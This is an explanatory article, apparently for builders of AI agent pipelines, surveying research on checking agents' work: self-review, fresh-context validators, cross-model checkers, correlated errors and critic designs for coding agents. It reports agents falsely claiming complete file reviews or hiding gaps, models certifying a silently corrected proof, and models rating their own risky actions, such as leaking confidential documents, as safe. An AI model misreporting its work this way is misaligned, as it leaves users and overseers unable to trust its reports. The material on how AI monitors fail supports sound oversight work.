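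A file counted as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%.

Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects the researchers had planted, such as a backup job that reported success while silently failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but they had at least warned their users.

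An agent can open a file without checking its contents. Some models certified a defective proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but have not established, that the models may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the proof as written.

These rates come from demanding reviews and may be lower elsewhere. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tested the tasks mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which could bias comparisons between models. A language model classified the claims in the reports, but a program determined which files the agents had opened.

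Dividing the work among more agents made reviews more complete, but it did not make agents more open about what they had left unfinished. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that the main agent gives part of its task. Requiring subagents raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

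When an agent falsely claims to have reviewed all its files, a builder can often catch it by comparing the list of files it had to review with the log of the files it opened. This comparison needs no second model and does not rely on the agent's account of its work. It detects unread files, but an agent that opens every file and misunderstands one will still pass.

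## The same model in a fresh context

The easiest separate validator to set up is the actor's own model in a new session, like the grader at Anthropic that Nowicki and Bhat described. It has the same knowledge and gaps as the actor, so any improvement over a self-check must come from the parts of the actor's context that the new session leaves out.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rated the same work when it appeared in different places in a conversation. Models often showed self-attribution bias, rating an action as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it.

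### One patch in three places

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's, and the software marks whose turn each piece of text belongs to. Suppose a coding agent has written a patch, a proposed change to a program. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of the patch in three formats:

- *Same turn*: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
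- *Previous turn*: the patch appears in one of the model's earlier replies, and the user then asks for a rating.
- *Fresh context*: a new conversation begins with a user's message that contains the patch and asks for a rating.

For the refund agent, the previous-turn format would mean asking "Was that refund correct?" at the end of the chat, and the fresh-context format would mean giving the order, the policy and the payment log to a new session.

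The researchers also varied who had actually written the patch, which was possible because software can insert another model's patch into a conversation as if the rating model had written it. If asking in a follow-up question raises ratings by itself, they should rise whoever wrote the patch, so a rise mainly for the model's own patches would mean that having written the patch matters.

### How far the ratings moved

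Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025. For code, they used real problems from open-source projects and ran each project's tests to see whether a patch worked. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.

They measured rating quality by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ratings in a fresh context reached 0.99. When models rated their own patches in the conversation that produced them, AUROC was 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

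Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. If every patch had gained two points, the ranking and the AUROC would have stayed the same.

Even a drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 can make a gate unreliable. Suppose the ratings of passing and failing patches follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is then √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the gate's pass mark is set to give a 5% false alarm rate, that distance determines the false acceptance rate.

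| Format | AUROC | Distance between averages | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 1.99 | 37% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 1.73 | 46% |

Only the AUROC column comes from the experiment. Real ratings are whole numbers and may not follow a normal distribution, so the last column is a rough guide.

In another test, the models had to decide whether to approve insecure patches. The researchers had planted misleading instructions in the project files and kept only the cases in which a model followed them and wrote insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. This ratio alone does not show how many insecure patches were approved, since it would fit a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

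A few ratings reversed completely. In a simulated office where an assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In an earlier paper on the same bias, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that were forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Because the click was forced, the lower ratings did not come just from consistency with an earlier judgement that the link was safe.

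### What causes the bias

Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues tried prompts that named the model itself as the author, named another model or named nobody. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own earlier turn changed the ratings much more.

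Another experiment did find that labels affect scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas. On a seven-point scale, a set labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than the same set labelled "another language model", whoever had really chosen it. That shift is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Labels probably have a small effect, which may matter more in creative tasks with no right answer. A builder can avoid it by not telling the checker who produced the work.

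Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of code, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

It is still unclear why position matters so much. A reader of the researchers' online summary, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, asked how much of the effect comes from having the work in the context twice and how much from the process that led to the work. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

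Opening a new session may not help if the builder copies the actor's reasoning into it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compares models that judged their own answers immediately with the same models as outside judges. When the outside judges could see the reasoning behind an answer, they approved answers at a rate similar to that of the self-judges. When they could not, the rates differed significantly. In that experiment, seeing the reasoning was enough to mislead a judge even in a separate session.

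### Testing a validator on the work it will judge

The bias was much weaker when models rated other models' patches. Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for these patches, even when they were presented as the rating model's own work. A team that tested its self-check on stored patches from other systems would therefore expect 0.99 but could get 0.89 in use. It would probably also set the wrong pass mark. Under the assumptions behind the table, a gate designed to accept 5% of failing patches would accept 46%.

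The paper is inconsistent about which models produced these figures. Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the validator throughout the main text, but in the caption to the plot of the same results, they describe GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. The comparison between formats holds either way, because 0.99, 0.92 and 0.89 all measure a model's ratings of its own patches. But if the caption is right, the comparison between a model's own work and another's also compares two validators, one of which may be better than the other.

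The broader conclusion does not depend on that pair. When the researchers had models rate one another's patches, the increases were largest where a model rated its own. But in scenarios about phishing and other computer threats, ratings shifted noticeably even though the model had not produced the actions it was rating. Testing a model on other systems' work may therefore reveal the bias in some settings but not in others.

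A better test uses the actor's own correct and incorrect results, in the exact format the pipeline will use. A team can also use this test to check whether a format that needs less computation is good enough. For example, a follow-up question in the original conversation can reuse stored computation, whereas a new session has to process its material from the beginning.

### Preferring one's own answer

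Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over alternatives. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which the rating of a single piece of work changes with its position in the conversation. A fresh context removes that cue, but the model may still favour its own style.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. This gap ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced the average gap by about 0.09 positions, so hiding names would not have solved the problem.

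A good model may rank its own answers first because they are better, so its rankings should be compared with other models' rankings of the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other models also ranked its answers best. Measured by this comparison, its self-preference was 0.97 positions, which is below the average. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so the results show that the models' rankings differ, but not which are right.

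Researchers also disagree about the cause. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models better at recognising their own text favour it more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead attribute the bias to familiarity. They found that models overrate text they can easily predict (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it.

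Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgement, because a model that cannot answer a question may also fail to recognise that its own answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this by comparing how a model votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Chae and colleagues found no overall preference for a model's own unlabelled story ideas after they accounted for the quality of each set of ideas and the strictness of each judge. That analysis excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The sets contained no writing by the models, so the result does not rule out a preference for familiar prose.

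Self-preference matters most when a validator chooses between drafts by different models. A validator that checks one refund has no competing answer to prefer. *Self-Attribution Bias* summarizes its experiments as showing that models are minimally lenient towards their own code when they review it in a fresh context.

### Failing to correct one's own error

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied a related failure. Tsui inserted the same error either into a model's own unfinished reply or into the user's message, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

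1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Here the model has to correct an error as it continues, whereas self-attribution bias concerns the rating it gives when asked for one. The blind spot was also large for errors the model had not made itself.

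Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were often already capable of correcting the error. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely contain corrections. The training data for models that reason at length contains many more corrections, and these models may have a smaller blind spot.

Errors that models make naturally are harder to catch. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as a user's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is roughly the share of missed errors that the same model would catch in a fresh context, although nobody had first asked the models to check their work. The low rate suggests that most of these errors survived for reasons that a new session does not remove.

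### How much a fresh session adds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compared self-review with review by the same model in a fresh session and found little benefit from the fresh session. In an experiment with 150 planted errors, self-review had an F1 score of 27.1% and fresh-session review had 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

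The fresh sessions found slightly fewer of the planted errors, 27.1% against 28.3%, but a larger share of the problems they reported were planted errors, 31.5% against 26.2%. Any advantage therefore came from making fewer reports that matched no planted error, and some of those reports may have described real faults. Song excluded one self-review run because its records might not have been raw model output. Including it would widen the gap to 4.1 points, which would be significant if this were the only comparison.

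*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that a second self-review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session's 28.6%. However, the second request told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which may have encouraged it to report problems that weren't there.

These results do not refute Khullar and colleagues, who measured how leniently models rate work, while Song measured whether models can find particular errors. A fresh context may reduce leniency without improving detection. Song's errors were also planted in separate sessions, so the self-reviewing model had not made them in its own conversation. In the code tests, self-attribution bias was weakest when somebody else had produced the work. Both studies also used simpler conversations than many real agent runs. Khullar and colleagues did not test long, many-turn runs or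 harnesses that summarise earlier turns, so the bias could be larger or smaller there.

The fresh sessions also tended to find the same errors as self-review. Of the planted errors that either a self-review or a fresh session found, both found 60% on average, compared with 52% for two fresh sessions. Song therefore saw no clear sign that a new context changes which errors a model finds. A fresh session on its own still missed almost three-quarters of the planted errors.

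## Whether a different model makes a better checker

A different model might know things the actor does not and make different mistakes, unlike a fresh session of the actor's own model. This is particularly likely if the model comes from another developer. Software engineers once hoped that different programmers would also make different mistakes, and two of them tested this in the 1980s.

### Programs that failed together

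In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority or stops if they disagree. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results. The benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only one input in a million.

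Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the 241 output values from each run with those of a heavily tested reference program.

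The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent programs would have done so about 127 times. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on every one of those 323. If their failures had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. (The two may have produced different wrong outputs, in which case a comparison would still have raised an alarm.)

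Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves common misconceptions. If the second explanation holds for AI agents, the errors an actor's self-check misses are the ones another model is most likely to share.

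The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some proponents of the method criticised them. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, combining 23 models with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent products and both had some failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs computed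 the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, with at least two programs wrong on each input.

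### How to measure what a validator adds

A validator can judge the actor's answer directly, without redoing the whole task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit as *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the actor's accuracy.

Suppose the actor answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the validator accepts 54 (90%) of the correct answers. If it also accepts 12 (30%) of the 40 wrong answers, then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are correct. That is 82%, a gain of 22 points over the actor's 60%. Now suppose the two models share many errors, so the validator accepts 28 (70%) of the wrong answers. Then only 54 of the 82 accepted answers, or 66%, are correct, and the gain falls to 6 points.

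In general, if the actor's accuracy is *a*, the validator accepts a share *t* of correct answers and its false acceptance rate is *f*, then

gain = *a t* / (*a t* + (1 − *a*) *f*) − *a*.

The gain is zero when *t* equals *f*, that is, when the validator accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones.

Verifier gain suits a pipeline that asks the actor for new answers until the validator accepts one. When Lu and colleagues ran such a pipeline with 144 combinations of actor and validator, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and it predicted better with ten attempts than with three.

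Verifier gain does not count the extra attempts that false alarms cause, though. A validator that accepted 10% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones would have a gain of 34 points in the example, but the actor would need about 16 attempts for each accepted answer. With the validator that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, it would need about 1.5. New attempts also help only if the actor sometimes gets the question right; an actor that misreads the return period every time will repeat the same wrong refusal.

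### The same model, a relative or another family

Lu and colleagues studied 37 openly available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their main comparison used 21 models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1), all trained further after learning to predict text. The nine benchmarks included school and competition maths, Sudoku, science questions and common-sense questions. Each model judged its own answers, those of models in its family and those of models in other families. It saw only the question and the answer, which the prompt presented as a student's. A model judging its own answers was therefore reviewing them in a fresh context, not doing a self-check.

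Validators from other model families produced the largest gains, and models judging their own answers produced the smallest. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

One possible reason is that newer models already check themselves while they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model has already missed any error that remains after this checking. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model families differ in many other ways.

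The researchers also measured how similar the models' solutions were, using a program that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, validators accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the actor's, and the gain from validation was smaller. How differently two models solve problems may therefore be a better guide to pairing them than who made them.

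The family labels are imperfect. DeepSeek made the DeepSeek models in this study by retraining Qwen models, so some pairs labeled as different families both derive from Qwen. This could make the advantage of using a checker from another family look smaller than it is. But a strong model that judges other families often judges weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot, and that could make the advantage look larger for strong models. All of the models in the study are also much less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

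*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with some of these problems by having six fairly small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the same set of wrong answers. Each model judged the errors of all six in a fresh context, without knowing which model had made them. After statistical adjustment for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its errors were, all six still accepted their own errors more readily, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

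A fresh context with the author hidden should remove self-attribution bias, so something else must cause this preference. In another test, Jin and colleagues asked the models to answer again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated it or was compatible with it 79% of the time. The models were probably misreading the image in the same way each time.

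Jin and colleagues also found a way to improve the check without changing the model. The model first answers the question again in a fresh context, which may produce a rival answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a shadow is on the left or the right. Another session answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the first answer is accepted only if the new answer supports it. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that did not rely on the proposed answer. In an earlier version of the test, asking the narrow question overturned 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also 12% of the correctly accepted ones.

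### Work that is easier to check than to do

Checking a finished Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, but solving it can require a long search. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on common-sense questions or specialist knowledge. Gains were also smaller for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), where checking the result takes about as much work as calculating it.

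A model can sometimes check an answer that it could not produce itself. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and found that the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them. Similarly, people who can't recall a name can sometimes pick it from a list.

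This is compatible with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on knowledge questions. Davidson and colleagues constructed the wrong answers that their models had to reject, while the validators in Lu and colleagues' study checked wrong answers that a model had given, which may be more convincing. Many of the knowledge questions required reasoning as well as recall.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but still accepted the old one as correct. Similarly, after a shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14, a validator that relied on memory could accept either limit. Giving the validator the current policy addresses the cause, whereas switching to another model would be an unreliable fix.

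*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The models' judgments were consistently right more often than the steps themselves were. A validator that approved every step would be right only as often as the steps were, so the models did find some errors, but the comparison does not show that they found most of them.

A less capable model may be good enough for such work with suitable instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models missed errors more often than leading ones, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, while their false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Small models could reliably find the errors with a varied set of 12 prompts. One prompt reduced missed errors almost to zero on most models, but this could be because the models rejected most proofs.

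### Errors that models share across developers

The advantage of using a checker from another model family may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

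More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Agreement rose by about 5.5 percentage points when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and by 2.2 points when the models shared a developer. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer or basic design mattered more than accuracy. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

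Mistakes in the official answers could explain some of this pattern, because good models would agree on the true answer and the leaderboard would mark them all wrong. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves.

Shared errors can affect a validator's false alarms as well as its detection rate. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader accepted wrong answers it shared with them, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A validator that compares the actor's work with its own solution has both problems.

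Newer models also make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and calculated how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that two models' failures are unrelated, and 1 means that they fail on the same questions. On a mixture of subjects, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set of questions, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 between families. Using a model from a different family therefore reduced the overlap only slightly.

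In a larger test, Chen gave 67 models 330 maths problems, 17 of which none of the models solved. The best model failed on 54, including those 17, and at least one other model solved each of the remaining 37. Other models could therefore have corrected about two-thirds of its errors, but only if there were a way to tell which model was right. In a separate test with 15 models, none of four methods for choosing a model for each question was clearly better than always using the best one.

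How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the kind of task. When Chen asked them 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, they never all got the same question wrong. When they had to write their own answers to those questions, they all failed the same 10. Agents' work usually resembles the written version, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every available model fails. However, a panel of five models graded the written answers and could have made mistakes.

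Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, looked at errors in judging. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 29 of those, or 9%. Their majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

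These results are less discouraging for a pipeline with one actor and one validator, since two judges with this correlation are still worth about 1.4 independent votes. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o, and the answer treated as correct was the one most of 100 people chose, which can be debatable. Finding the best judge required knowing the correct answers, so a builder would need a test set to choose it.

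Newer models seem to differ more when they check agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models judge whether work met a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on average on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. In coding, GPT-5.4 was especially strict and often treated optional conditions as required, so some of the errors that only it made were false alarms.

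Whether a 20% overlap is low depends on how often the validators are wrong. If overlap means the errors two validators share as a percentage of all errors made by either, two validators with independent errors would overlap by 20% when each misjudged a third of the cases. They would overlap by about 5% when each misjudged a tenth. The 20% figure shows that these validators are not interchangeable, but not that their errors are independent.

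A validator may also become less reliable when the actor changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and it recommends remeasuring a validator's error rates whenever the actor changes. It also found that adding model judges that miss the same errors can increase the chance of accepting a wrong answer.

### A second review by the same model or another one

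Song compared these options on 30 pieces of work: ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all, and each contained five planted errors. In the full experiment, Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a total of 900 reviews.

The table shows how many of the planted errors two reviews found together. The p-values account for Song's three comparisons. One piece of work is missing from the middle row because a GPT-5.4 review failed.

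| Two reviews by one model | Errors found | One review by each model | Errors found | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in two fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) | 0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 in two sessions | 76 of 145 (52.4%) | Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) | 0.18 |
| Claude twice in the original conversation | 53 of 150 (35.3%) | Claude in the original conversation and GPT-5.4 | 77 of 150 (51.3%) | 0.008 |

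The first fresh Claude review found 56 errors and missed 94. A second fresh Claude review found 8 of those 94, and GPT-5.4 found 29. The added detection rate was therefore about 9% for the same model and 31% for the different model. However, the first check here was a fresh review, not a self-check. The last row of the table is closer to a self-check followed by an outside review, and the mixed pair did better there too.

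GPT-5.4 may have added more because it was a better reviewer. It found 64 errors on its own, while three rounds of fresh Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29. If different blind spots were the main reason, the mixed pair should have clearly beaten two GPT-5.4 reviews, but it found only slightly more errors, and the difference was not statistically significant. Song therefore could not separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a stronger one.

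A weak outside model did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 24.0% when it saw the original request and 27.0% when it did not, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. A slightly larger share of Gemini's reports matched planted errors, but it found fewer of those errors than Claude did. A builder who picks a cheap model from another company just to have a different one may therefore lose more from missed errors than they gain from the difference.

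The type of work also seemed to matter. On tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model scored higher than all four with Claude alone. On programs, Claude in a fresh session scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each category contained only ten pieces of work.

Outside models also raised some false alarms apparently because they did not recognize a feature or tool. Of their 1,995 reports that matched no planted error, Song used an unvalidated keyword search to attribute 187 to the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist. A refund agent's validator could raise a similar false alarm if it did not recognize a new payment method. Giving it a list of the methods the shop accepts would probably prevent this.

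The study's only author, Song, discloses serious gaps in the records. The same-model reviews have no raw model output, so nobody can check them against what Claude wrote. Song also left out 14 failed calls to outside models, so the results describe those models only when they return a usable review. The pair in the first row of the table was among the best of several possible pairs. But across the three rounds, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of fresh Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%, so the advantage did not depend on choosing that pair.

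A possible scoring bias against Claude is harder to dismiss. A program matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors, partly by looking for Korean keywords, and Song did not check the matches by hand. In the first round, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean. Claude may therefore have found errors it got no credit for, in which case the true advantage of adding GPT-5.4 is smaller than the table shows.

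## A separate critic for coding agents

Song counted how many planted errors reviewers found. In a pipeline, the agent then has to repair each error without breaking something else. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a second model review coding agents' work, returned its findings to the agents and graded the agents' final work.

The researchers, from Cornell University and Alibaba, compared 17 designs for checking a coding agent's work, including 13 in which the agent checked its own. They tested seven coding models from five Chinese developers on 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the code the agent changes. They planned for each model to attempt each task three times under each design.

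### Four ways to organise the checks

The designs fall into four layers, according to when the harness intervenes:

1. *Initial instructions* ask the agent, before it starts, to run its finished work the way a user would and to fix any faults it sees.
2. *Reminders during the work* ask the agent to run what it has just changed. The harness sends up to four, either after each edit or every third turn.
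3. *Self-checks at completion* begin when the agent tries to finish. The harness sends one message that asks the agent to inspect or run its work, or tells it that the work is incomplete.
4. *Independent review* gives the work to a critic before the harness accepts it.

Without the reminders, only 6% to 14% of the turns in which agents edited files were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

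The third layer, which Zhang and colleagues call "completion gates", can do little to keep an agent working, because the harness accepts the agent's next attempt to finish regardless of what happened in between. In the strictest version, the agent receives a message saying that an automated check has found the task incomplete. No such check has taken place, and the agent gets this message whether its solution is correct or wrong.

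The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, an inexpensive Alibaba model. It starts in a fresh context with the task and the agent's changes, and it can run commands in the agent's working environment. Its instructions are to list the requirements, weight them by importance and test each one by running the program. It has to work out the expected result itself rather than reuse the agent's code, and it may count a requirement as met only if a test has shown that it is. It can write temporary tests in a separate folder but may not change the agent's work.

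If the critic objects, the agent receives a list of unmet requirements and the critic's explanation. In the standard design, the harness accepts the agent's next delivery without another review, so the critic can force one more round of work but can't block a bad result.

### Gains and costs

Without an added check, the agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the change in these rates, in percentage points averaged over the seven models, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without the check. Each range covers the designs in that layer.

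| Type of check | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-checks at completion | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 (rejection only) | 1.48–1.56 (rejection only) |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

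The best critic design on each benchmark removed a little over a fifth of the failures (9.5 of 44.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.6 of 29.1 on SWE-bench). This net figure leaves out errors that the critic found but the agent failed to repair, and it subtracts any correct solutions that the agent broke in response to a false alarm. It is therefore closer to what a user cares about than a detection rate or an added detection rate would be.

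Rejecting every first attempt is expensive because the main model resumes work whether or not anything is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after a rejection, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to review their changes. They also changed files in 86% to 96% of the rejected runs. A critic triggers more work only when it rejects an attempt. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, a million output tokens also cost less from the critic ($1.19) than from Qwen3.7-Max ($5.37).

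That price difference won't hold for every pipeline. DeepSeek V4-Flash, the cheapest of the seven actors, cost $0.30 per million output tokens, so the critic cost four times as much per token as the actor. Builders who use a cheap actor can expect a higher critic-to-actor cost ratio than the averages suggest.

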